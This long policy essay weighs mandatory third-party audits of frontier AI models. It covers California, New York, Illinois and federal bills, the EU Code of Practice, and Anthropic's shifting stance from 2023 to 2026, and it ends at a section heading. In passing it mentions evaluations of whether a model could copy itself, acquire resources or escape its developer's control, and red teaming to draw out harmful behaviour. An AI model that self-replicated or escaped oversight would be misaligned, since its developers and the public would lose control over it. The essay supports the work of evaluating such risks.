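# Should third-party audits of frontier AI models be mandatory? The arguments of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta

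## What a third-party audit is and where the law requires one

A third-party audit of an AI model is an examination of the model, or of the company that built it, by a body that is neither the developer nor its customer. The debate over mandatory audits concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. Only a handful of companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. For most of the field's short history, these companies have tested their own models, decided for themselves whether the results were good enough for release, and chosen when to give outsiders access and how much to give them.

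That is changing, though so far more through promises than through law. By December 2026, one American state had passed a law requiring the use of outside evaluators, and there were three rival proposals in Congress for a national regime. All four companies had told the White House that they would hire an external auditor by the end of the month.

Two documents come up throughout the debate. A safety framework is a developer's published rules for assessing severe risks and deciding when to release a model. A risk report is the developer's periodic written assessment of the severe risks its models pose and how it is reducing them. "Severe" has a fairly settled legal meaning in the United States. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1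 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. State laws use much the same figures. So most of this debate leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and other things people audit AI systems for.

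### Four activities that share a name

Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release a model that could seriously help a novice with a biological weapon until safeguards block that help. At least four different checks could be called an audit of this promise, and they can produce different results for the same company in the same week.

Outside testing examines the model itself. An evaluator (the organisation running the test) gets access to the model, tries to extract dangerous help from it, and records how far it got. The result describes the model under the test conditions, which matter a good deal. A tester with a week and the public version of a product will find less than one with two months and a version without its safeguards. The evaluator may also never learn what the developer did with the result.

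In a review of the risk report, the evaluator reads the developer's claim that the biological risk is low, asks for the evidence behind it, and judges whether the evidence supports it. The review can cover matters that no test of the model would show, such as whether anyone monitors how staff use an unreleased model. Its weakness is that the evaluator works largely from material the developer chose to produce.

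A compliance audit more narrowly checks whether the company did what its framework or the law commits it to do. The auditor looks for records that the biological tests took place before release and that the right executive signed the decision, but does not judge whether the tests were any good. A developer that promises little can pass easily, so the value of a clean compliance audit depends largely on how demanding the framework is.

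Government testing can use the same methods as outside testing, but the government holds the results. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. CAISI doesn't depend on developers for fees, and it is close to officials who could act on its findings.

Legislators and commentators often blur these activities. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine state, European and voluntary regimes, uses both "third-party evaluator" and "third-party auditing" for the same clause of a California bill. This is understandable, but it obscures the choice of which activity to require. An evaluator may spend a month attacking a model, while an accountant may check that a committee met on the right dates. Both are third parties, but a law that requires one kind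 of work does not thereby require the other.

### Five questions for any mandate

A mandate is a legal duty to undergo a third-party audit, as opposed to an agreement that a company can leave. Anyone drafting one has to settle five things:

1. Which developers and models does it cover?
2. Who picks the auditor, and who pays?
3. What may the auditor see?
4. When does the audit happen?
5. What follows from a bad result?

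Coverage, meaning which models and developers a law applies to, may matter most in deciding whether the law has any effect. Legislators can't simply write "the most dangerous models" into a statute, so they use proxies. The usual proxy is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, and the usual American threshold is 10²⁶ operations. Many drafters add a revenue or spending test to exempt small firms.

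The problem is that few models exceed that threshold. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the training compute of notable models, listed only three above 10²⁶: Grok 3 and Grok 4 from xAI, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more fell between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. These outside estimates could be too high or too low. If they are roughly right, a law with the American threshold would cover xAI and OpenAI, but not Anthropic, Google or Meta. The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵, which covers all of these models, and its AI Office can also designate a model below it. The July text of FRONTIER, by contrast, would let the responsible official raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it, even though developers keep getting more capability out of the same compute.

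The main options for choosing and paying an auditor are for the developer to hire any firm it likes, for the developer to hire from a list of government-licensed firms, or for the government to do the audit itself. The auditor's access can be limited to conversation with the public product, or it can include internal records, staff and the model without its safeguards. An audit before release can stop a bad release but also delays good ones, while an annual audit delays no releases but may come after several models are already out. The consequences range from an embarrassing published summary, through fines, to a power to block, which is legal authority to stop, delay or reverse a release.

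### How legislators have answered

The table gives the main measures as they stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Role of outsiders | Coverage | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Annual compliance audit | Models over 10²⁶ operations that cost at least $100 million to train | Governor vetoed it, September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | None required; developers disclose whether they used a third party | Over 10²⁶ operations; developer revenue of at least $500 million a year | Law since September 2025, without its audit clause |
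| New York RAISE Act | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | Law since December 2025, without its audit clause |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compulsory third-party evaluation | Developers of covered frontier models | Enacted 2026 |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Compulsory third-party evaluation | Models over $5 million in compute, from developers with over $100 million in such costs in a year | Not close to approval in mid-2026 |
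| Massachusetts S. 2630 | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | Under discussion in mid-2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Outside testing, with two exceptions | Over 10²⁵ operations, or by designation | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Annual compliance audit; for the largest firms, also assessment by a licensed body | Over 10²⁶ operations, plus revenue and spending tests | In the House; a revised version has followed |
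| MONITOR Act | Independent verification within a licensing system | Advanced models | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Frontier developers | Discussion draft |

The first attempt was California's SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, which would have required developers to retain an independent auditor every year from 2026 to check their compliance with the bill. It would also have placed duties on auditors and on the operators of large computing clusters, and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In the passage of his veto message that CSIS quotes, he wrote that by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, the bill "could give the public a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so. That objection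 concerns which models the bill covered and has little bearing on the idea of an audit.

Newsom then commissioned an expert report, which proposed third-party evaluation in June 2025. By then Wiener was working on SB 53, a lighter successor whose first version had no audit clause. A July amendment required developers to retain a third-party evaluator, but the final text, which Newsom signed in September, dropped that requirement. It does require developers to disclose whether they used a third party.

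New York's RAISE Act also began with an audit requirement, which met what CSIS calls fierce opposition. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, but the audit requirement was gone by the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, leaving a disclosure requirement like California's. CSIS attributes the loss of both states' audit clauses to industry resistance, though the companies' own letters show that they did not all want the same thing.

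A disclosure duty has some value because a company that gives no third party access has to say so on the record, where journalists, customers and perhaps one day a court can find it. But a company can say it "used a third party" whether the exercise lasted two days or two months, so readers learn little from the disclosure unless the company adds detail.

In mid-2026, CSIS described Illinois's recently approved SB 315 as making third-party evaluation a hard obligation. The bill also puts duties on the evaluators. *Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 report from the American Enterprise Institute, counts Illinois, California and New York as the three states that have enacted frontier AI laws. Of the three, only Illinois requires developers to bring in an outsider. The Illinois law fits poorly with CSIS's general finding that the heavier state bills fail and only those that mirror existing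 industry practice pass. One case doesn't overturn that finding, but it shows that an audit clause can get through a legislature, which was reasonable to doubt after California and New York. The Michigan bill has a similar clause, and CSIS expects that it may still fail as California's did.

### The European Code and its exceptions

European law does not require outside evaluation either. The EU's AI Act gives developers of the most capable general-purpose models four extra duties: to evaluate the model (internally or externally), assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and keep it secure. Because the Act states these duties broadly, a separate document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, provides the detail. Companies may sign the Code as a way of meeting the duties.

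The Code goes further than the Act. A signatory commits to having independent outsiders evaluate its model, unless the model is similar to an existing one that already counts as safe enough or the signatory cannot find adequate experts.

The exception for companies that cannot find qualified experts is sensible in a young field, because a duty to hire people who do not exist would halt releases. But it relies heavily on the company's own judgement, since the company does the searching and has some interest in finding nobody. How often the exception applies will depend on how many competent evaluators there are and how sceptically the AI Office treats a company that reports finding none.

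The commitment was among the most disputed parts of the drafting, even in this form. Industry representatives objected that it went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning researcher who chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the evaluator commitment, and Meta refused to sign any of the Code.

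### Washington's voluntary arrangements

No federal statute requires a third-party audit of a frontier model. The executive branch instead has a growing set of voluntary arrangements, most of them from 2026.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a restricted release to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. The Trump administration had opposed most regulation of AI developers, but according to CSIS, Mythos led it to briefly consider a government review of the most capable models before release. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, described a possible order under which models would be released only "after they've been proven safe". The executive order of 2 June instead set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to a model before deployment. CAISI, which already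 had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CSIS does not list Meta among the companies with agreements.

Ten days after the order, the government used export controls to block everyone except US citizens from accessing Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models. The government can therefore restrict a model without an audit law, but it has no regular procedure for telling developers in advance what an examiner will look at and what result would lead to a restriction.

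On 29 September President Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman of OpenAI among the signatories, along with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The companies promised to put "robust internal controls" in place, hire an "independent external auditor" to assess whether those controls work, and have a board committee read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text says it may make sense, over time, to turn these steps into law.

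A White House task force took charge of the accord. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in October that the task force had adopted its charter. Deadlines followed in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December 2026 each company is to hire its auditor, form an internal team on model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due on 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to hold a first board review by the same date.

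Oddly, the auditor is due a month before the standards it is meant to audit against. An innocent reason may be that a good auditor could help shape the standards, but it would then be less independent when auditing against them. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord describes an audit of controls, which is close to a compliance audit, so an auditor could do everything in it without testing whether a model can help with weapons.

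### The bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a law requiring third-party audits of frontier AI models. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

FRONTIER came from a partnership between Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that an earlier draft of theirs would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Obernolte introduced FRONTIER in July, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes its aim as uniform national standards in place of a patchwork. The July text provides for two different audits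 and answers all five questions for each.

The lighter audit applies to any "large" frontier developer, defined as one with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over the previous three years. Once a year, the developer must hire a third party to check whether it has complied with its own framework. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the work to be done on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Since the bill also requires developers to comply with their frameworks, any breach the auditor finds is a violation of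 federal law, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each day it continues.

Stricter rules apply to "very large" developers, which have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They must also retain an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. Unlike a compliance auditor, this body judges whether the framework and the company's practices are adequate. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. This assessment is closer to a review of a risk report than to anything in the state laws, and it also covers models that the company uses only internally. The evaluator reports at least every six months, to the government and the developer simultaneously, so the company cannot negotiate the wording first. The report must also describe any material limit on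 what the evaluator could see.

After a bad report, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about the evaluator's recommendations. The evaluator then has seven days to say whether that is enough. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer must send the key findings and the evaluator's opinion to the Commerce Department. If the evaluator believes a catastrophe is imminent, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

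There is a gap between those two outcomes. A developer can be fined for failing to hire an evaluator, give it access, reply to its report or publish, but not for failing to carry out the recommended fix. It could receive an opinion that its plans are inadequate, file it on time and continue as before, as long as nobody judged the danger imminent. The July text requires the Commerce Department to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, so regulators might close the gap. Publicity would put some pressure on developers in the meantime.

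Evaluators would have a reason to be strict, because an evaluator would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to fall short, unless it had flagged the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. Lawsuits would add almost no pressure, because the bill shields licensed evaluators from liability for catastrophes unless their own wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

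The timing of this regime, like the European exception, depends on the supply of evaluators. The Commerce Department has 180 days to write the licensing rules but no deadline for issuing the first licence. The duty to retain an evaluator begins a year after the department licenses the first one with capacity to take a client. If no applicant meets the standard, that duty never begins, although the annual compliance audit would start regardless.

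Trahan has since issued a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's name on it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares that version with its two newer rivals. In all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would run a system of evaluations, and the government could block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, unlike the June draft, which included a three-year override. The Illinois requirement could therefore remain in force alongside a federal one. Hashim, Irwin and Ford rate the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

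The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, would create a licensing system in which an advanced model needs approval before release. The July text of FRONTIER, by contrast, allows a model's release unless the Secretary intervenes. Both bills leave the examination to independent verification organisations. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. That overstates the formal similarity, because the June framework is voluntary, though a company that remembers the export-control order may feel pressure to take part.

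The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. Its sponsors first published an outline on 19 November, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models against government safety standards before any internal or external deployment. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that looked unacceptably dangerous. Developers would no longer pay their own examiners, but the government would have to find enough capable examiners willing to work for a government salary. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three proposals and think its greatest weakness is delay. The Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures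 would not take effect for 18 months.

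## Anthropic's 2024 case for government-backed testing

In March 2024, six months before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Anthropic published *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy*. Its opening reads like a call for a mandate, claiming that frontier systems already need third-party oversight to validate their safety. The detailed proposals are much more cautious. Anthropic expected the law to require such testing eventually, but in the meantime it mostly asked governments for money and experiments.

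The post is mainly about outside testing of the model itself. Anthropic also wanted third parties to check companies' own testing procedures, which is closer to a compliance audit. Its concerns were broader than the definitions of catastrophe in the current bills, and included election integrity and harmful discrimination as well as national security.

### Why a company's own tests are not enough

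Anthropic's argument starts from a gap in existing law. Most regulation depends on how a product is used, so one agency oversees medical software and another oversees lending. Anthropic called Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini "everything machines" because a single model underlies a vast number of products, each of which inherits some of the model's capabilities and weaknesses. No sector regulator is responsible for the model itself. This is a good reason to examine models as well as products, but it doesn't settle who should examine them.

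Anthropic argued that developers' testing of their own models was insufficient because it relies on decisions that individual private companies make about themselves. Its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, already committed it to test its models and deploy only those that passed, and other developers were adopting similar frameworks. But Anthropic said testing had to be broadly trusted and apply to everyone building frontier systems.

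Voluntary testing by a competent outsider could earn the public's trust without any law. But the developer most in need of testing may decline it, and only a legal duty would cover that developer. Anthropic's reasoning therefore supports a mandate more strongly than its recommendations did.

The post then cites food, medicine, cars and aerospace, which all have product safety standards and testing regimes. These examples show that compulsory testing is normal in risky industries, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone was ready to test AI. Crash tests work because engineers broadly agree on what a crash does to a body and can repeat the experiment. There was no comparable agreement on how to show that a language model could not help someone make a pathogen, and Anthropic conceded that the right standards were still unclear.

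Anthropic addressed its last argument to people who dislike regulation. It argued that a major accident without a testing regime in place would probably lead to "knee-jerk" rules that were stifling and ineffective, so it would be better to design good rules beforehand. Anthropic offered no historical example to support this forecast. The June 2026 export controls on two of its models, which followed no regular procedure, fit part of the forecast, but it is hard to say whether a testing law would have prevented them.

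### Two stages and three kinds of tester

Anthropic sketched a two-stage testing regime. Developers would first run a fast, automated screen for a wide range of dangers. If the screen found a possible problem, a slower and more thorough examination would follow, probably with human experts trying to draw out the dangerous behaviour. The screen would lean towards false alarms, presumably because wasting some experts' time is better than releasing a dangerous model to the public.

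That lean matters because the experts examine only the models that the screen flags. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that the screen flags 90 of every 100 dangerous models and the experts correctly identify 80% of those. Together they catch 72 of the 100. Better experts could raise that number to 90 at most.

Anthropic also proposed that companies do the screening themselves, so an outsider might never look closely at a model whose developer reported a clean result. Third-party checks on companies' testing procedures would reduce this problem, and they deserve more space than they get in the post.

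The screen may not be worth having for new flagship models. Anthropic wanted the regime to cover only a narrow set of the most compute-intensive systems, so experts could perhaps examine every one. The screen makes more sense for the frequent updates between major releases, because fully examining each update would be slow and expensive.

Only a small part of this testing would be compulsory. Anthropic proposed specific, legally mandated tests where companies clearly had poor incentives to govern themselves and the gain in public safety outweighed the burden of regulation. It thought national security was the area ready for third-party testing. The tests would look for capabilities such as meaningfully speeding up the creation of biological weapons or carrying out complex cyberattacks. Governments have a natural advantage here because some of the knowledge needed to judge the answers is classified.

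Anthropic expected three kinds of organisation to do the testing:

- Private firms would build evaluations under contract, as the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific had already done for Anthropic. They might also carry out legally required tests, much as accounting firms audit company books.
- Universities would run their own testing programmes, some of them under government supervision.
- Government agencies would directly carry out a relatively small number of mandated tests, for example on national security.

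The post gives little detail on three of the five questions that any mandate has to settle. It doesn't specify what access testers should have or exactly when they should do their work. Anthropic wrote that if a test had a bad result, it would change how it deployed the model, perhaps by removing a capability or by offering the model only to customers whose identity it had checked, and would make sure the relevant agencies knew. It did not propose giving anyone the power to block a release.

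### How much Anthropic asked for

Anthropic expected that some form of third-party testing would "ultimately" be a legal requirement for widely deploying AI models. It said that nobody yet knew what testing would be appropriate or effective, and that the way to learn was to build a prototype and gather evidence. Companies would first do practice runs, sometimes with a third party watching, to find out whether the tests worked and whether an outsider could validate them.

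More immediately, Anthropic wanted more public funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and for the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed CAISI. It also wanted public computing resources so that academics and officials could study frontier models without depending on the companies that make them. Anthropic's *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023) had already argued that regulators can't manage what they can't measure, and so recommended raising NIST's AI funding by $15 million over its 2023 level, a very small sum compared with the cost of building frontier models.

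Anthropic called its approach "minimal viable policy". It argued that regulations burden both the regulator and the regulated and are hard to remove once passed. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who worked on its policy, expanded on this in his newsletter, *Import AI*, in June 2024. He looked back at GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because its staff, including Clark, feared misuse. All the misuses they listed happened, but mostly with far better models released much later, and the effects so far had been less serious than they expected. The cost of training such a model also fell from roughly $50,000 to a few hundred dollars, so restricting it would have had little lasting effect.

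Clark concluded that people who can foresee a risk are still bad at predicting its timing and severity. He was therefore wary of giving governments powers based on one forecast, since "policy is a ratchet" and governments rarely give powers back. He wrote that he increasingly disagreed with proposals to license AI developers and create new bureaucracies that could delay deployment. Third-party measurement was one of the few ideas he still backed with confidence, because better facts would help under almost any forecast.

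This is a reasonable case for measuring first, but neither Clark's essay nor the March post gives a test for deciding when enough has been learned from the practice runs. The ratchet is a reason to avoid powers that may prove unnecessary, but Clark himself accepted that significant regulation might be needed if capabilities kept growing as he expected, in which case waiting could also do harm. Requiring poor incentives to be "clear" doesn't help much, because someone has to judge when they are, and Anthropic did not propose who.

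### What had changed since 2023

In June 2023, nine months before the March post, Anthropic had asked for considerably more. Its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* responded to a request from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US telecommunications agency, for views on how to hold AI developers accountable. The comment recommended that the government "mandate external red teaming" before developers release advanced models. Red teaming means deliberately attacking a model to find out what harmful behaviour it can produce. A central body such as NIST could do it, or many outside researchers with access to the model.

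| | June 2023 comment | March 2024 post |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | External red teaming as a precondition for releasing advanced models | Expected "ultimately"; a small set of mandated tests |
| What comes first | High-quality outside red teaming | Practice runs and public funding |
| Coverage | Based on capability, with 10²⁶ operations as a stopgap | The most compute-intensive systems, with no figure |
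| Access for outsiders | More than an ordinary customer gets, including fine-tuning | Not specified |
| After a bad result | Halt deployment and notify regulators if safeguards are insufficient | The developer changes how it deploys the model and informs agencies |
| Before training | Confidential registration of large training runs with the government | Not mentioned |

The 2023 comment was also more specific about how an audit would work. Anthropic explained that auditors who use a model only as a customer does would miss things, because a model can often perform new and complex tasks after fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular kind of data. A malicious user might fine-tune the model, so auditors must be able to do so too. But giving them the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would create a serious risk of theft. As a compromise, Anthropic proposed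 an interface that would let auditors fine-tune the model without seeing the weights. It was building one for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that had been testing since November 2022 whether Anthropic's model could copy itself and acquire resources.

The two documents are closer than the table suggests, since both put building the capacity to test ahead of requiring tests. They differ in that Anthropic recommended a requirement in 2023 but predicted one in 2024. In 2023 it wanted testers in place first because people with the necessary skills worked almost exclusively at AI companies. It also warned officials that evaluation was less mature than outsiders assumed. One widely used test of social bias had taken eight people six months to build, and other developers still had no working public version of it.

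Anthropic's position on testing softened after the summer of 2023. Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, telling senators that new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests before any public release. By June 2024, according to Fortune's *Anthropic calls for AI red teaming to be standardized* (2024), the company was suggesting that policymakers fund and "encourage" third-party red teaming.

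Anthropic did not explain the change in the March post, and the possible reasons are hard to separate. Evaluation had proved difficult, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Red teaming and model evaluations*, a statement from late 2023. But it had told the NTIA the same thing while still recommending a mandate, so difficulty alone is a weak explanation. Voluntary options had also grown. The White House had secured safety commitments from AI companies in July 2023, and the British government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* announced a public testing body that would work closely with a new American one. Clark's essay suggests that he, at least, had changed his mind about government power. Anthropic's growing business also gave it commercial reasons to prefer lighter rules. The softer phase was short, since *Mandatory testing of AI systems needed soon, Anthropic CEO says* (Miller,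 2024) reported that by November 2024 Amodei expected mandatory testing to be necessary within the next year or so.

### What critics made of it

The main published criticism was that Anthropic was asking for too little. Zvi Mowshowitz covered the post within days in *AI #57*, an issue of his weekly newsletter. He called third-party evaluation "a fine start", but thought it fell short of the minimum a company should propose if it took the risk of human extinction seriously. He read the emphasis on light burdens as support for safety measures only where they would not interfere much with business. That is a little unfair, as Anthropic did propose compulsory tests for the most dangerous capabilities. He was right, though, that much of the post is about the dangers of regulating badly and little of it is about what would justify regulating firmly.

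*What is up with Anthropic's public communications?*, a LessWrong discussion from June 2024, took up the same complaint after Clark's essay. One commenter wrote that Anthropic's policy team seemed to have advocated almost nothing beyond voluntary commitments and optional evaluations, but credited Amodei for his Senate testimony. The article under discussion was more sympathetic to Clark. It agreed with him that the most urgent need was to find out what models could do and build the capacity to intervene later, and objected mainly to Anthropic's habit of warning against overreach without explaining the stakes.

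Critics also compared the post with Anthropic's conduct. The company released its Claude 3 models the same month, and the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter, citing a Politico report, wrote that the UK's AI Safety Institute had no chance to test them before release. It quoted Clark as saying "pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement". A reader of the newsletter replied that the Politico article contained several inaccuracies and was disputed as a source, so this episode is weak evidence against Anthropic.

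Anthropic's next major model got a practice run of the kind the post described. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the British institute tested a near-final version before release and shared its results with its American counterpart. It infers that the testers had only shallow access, since Anthropic would probably have mentioned deeper access. If that is right, the test fell short of the standard Anthropic had described to the NTIA a year earlier. Practice runs are also easy to stop. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that the company declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British institute.

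### Where the argument is weakest

Anthropic said a testing regime could fail in two ways. The tests might be easy to run but fail to measure safety, and so achieve nothing. Or they might measure safety well but be so hard to run that only rich companies could afford them, which would shut out smaller developers.

Useless tests seem a greater danger than burdensome ones, at least for the narrow group of models Anthropic had in mind. The company told the NTIA that the weights of an advanced model might represent tens of millions of dollars of computing or more. A firm that can spend that much can probably pay for a serious examination. Staff time may be harder to spare, since Anthropic found that supporting ARC's work took up a lot of its employees' attention. But a weak test could do harm by giving a dangerous model an official pass. The two-stage design doesn't remove this danger, because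 a cheap and shallow test would be most tempting at the automated screening stage.

Anthropic also claimed that third-party testing can reduce regulatory capture, the bending of rules or regulators towards the interests of the firms they oversee. It reasoned that testing builds expertise outside the large companies, whereas a consortium led by industry might favour expensive requirements that its biggest members can easily meet. Zvi agreed that third parties are less open to capture than such a consortium. But such a consortium is easily captured, so it matters more whether third parties are less open to capture than a government agency with its own testers. That depends on who pays the third parties and where they get their expertise.

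Anthropic's own account gives some reason to worry on both counts. One form of private testing it described was a contractor hired by the developer. In 2023 it told the NTIA that auditors still relied heavily on people who worked at the AI companies, and that this created conflicts of interest. As a remedy, it suggested that auditors and developers exchange staff, which would spread expertise but could also bring the two sides closer together. The claim about capture is most convincing for testers with public funding and their own technical staff, which is perhaps the best argument for Anthropic's request for money.

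Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, also raised an objection about funding. In the institute's *Big Tech moves fast, DC doesn't*, she argued that audits leave under-resourced third parties to police companies worth billions of dollars. She was discussing Senate plans, not Anthropic's post, but her objection applies to any regime that requires testing before it funds the testers.

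Anthropic mainly sells access to closed models, so its conflict of interest is clearest on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. It admitted that it was "not an impartial actor here" and lacked the legitimacy to decide what developers should be allowed to release openly, but it still described what safety would require of them. If testers found that a closed model could help with a serious misuse, its developer could block such requests or restrict who could fine-tune it. The developer of an open-weight model with the same ability would have to train it to refuse, and make that training withstand any attempt to remove it by fine-tuning.

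Zvi replied that this is impossible because, on the evidence so far, anyone with the weights can quickly remove such training. If he is right, the requirement amounts to a ban on openly releasing any model with a sufficiently dangerous capability, and Anthropic's cautious wording hid how severe it was. Such a ban would hurt Anthropic's open-weight competitors but not its own business. That is a good reason to examine the argument closely, but it doesn't make the argument wrong, and Zvi made the technical point more bluntly than Anthropic did.

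Anthropic proposed that legitimate third parties define a narrow set of serious misuses and then apply the same tests to open and closed models. Companies would no longer choose the threshold themselves. Failing a test would still have unequal consequences, because a closed developer can add safeguards and try again, while an open-weight developer may have no safeguard that lasts.

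## Anthropic's move to a legal mandate by 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a federal law requiring outside evaluation of its own models and those of its largest competitors. In March 2024 it had asked only for practice runs and public funding. Its view of the danger had changed more than its view of auditing, which it still described as an immature field.

### Disclosure before audits

California's SB 1047 included an annual compliance audit. In July 2024, Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it, mainly to stop the state from punishing developers before any harm had occurred. The amended bill kept the audit requirement, and in August Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Because he was judging the bill as a whole, his letter suggests that Anthropic would accept a mandatory audit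 but doesn't show that it wanted one.

Late that year, an Anthropic employee explained in an online discussion why the company had not committed to a strong third-party audit. The employee knew of no outside body that could perform one, so the idea felt like "a fabricated option". A member of METR, a nonprofit evaluator that grew out of ARC's testing team, partly disagreed. METR was short of staff and could not promise to test every leading company's models at short notice. But it saw the companies' reluctance to share access and information as the bigger obstacle, especially for work that took little labour, such as having a METR employee observe from inside a company. Anthropic took up the idea of an inside observer in 2026.

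In the meantime, Anthropic campaigned for disclosure. In March 2025 it responded to a draft from Newsom's expert group, pointing out that no law required frontier companies to have a safety policy, publish one or document their tests. It wanted governments to fix this in a "light-touch way". Anthropic mentioned third-party testing as something it already did but didn't propose requiring it, although Amodei had predicted a mandate four months earlier.

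Anthropic later helped pass SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and, in early 2026, SB 315 in Illinois. Amodei has since described all three as transparency legislation, but the Illinois law also requires developers to bring in an evaluator.

### External review in Anthropic's own policy

Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It introduced risk reports, which the company publishes every three to six months, and a procedure for outsiders to review them. Anthropic sends the reviewer the report within a week of giving it to the board, redacting only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. It asks the reviewer to publish comments within 30 days on whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, where the reviewer disagrees and whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable.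 The reviewer may criticise Anthropic, including its conduct during the review, but may not disclose confidential information.

This is a demanding procedure, but Anthropic has to use it only in narrow circumstances. It promised to "work toward" regular external review and made a review compulsory only when two conditions hold together:

- The report covers a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.
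- The public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions.

Anthropic's own officials and governing bodies decide whether each condition holds. A model that could help with a biological weapon but could not greatly speed up AI research would not trigger a mandatory review. Even when a review takes place, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy decide whether the risk assessment is adequate, and they may do so before the reviewer has finished. The policy also provides for a compliance audit about once a year, in which a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures.

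Later versions strengthened the review somewhat. According to Anthropic's change log (2026), version 3.2 in April let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the company's board, request a review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July, specifies that a review the trust requests may be private, and also lets Anthropic divide a report among several reviewers by subject. A biologist and a security specialist may each review their own part of the report better, but then perhaps nobody outside the company judges the whole.

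The February policy already pointed towards a mandate. Anthropic wrote that its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant frontier developers. The third parties would decide which developers had to argue that their systems were safe, and whether those arguments were good enough. Anthropic gave national regulation as one way to do this.

### Why Amodei thought transparency no longer sufficed

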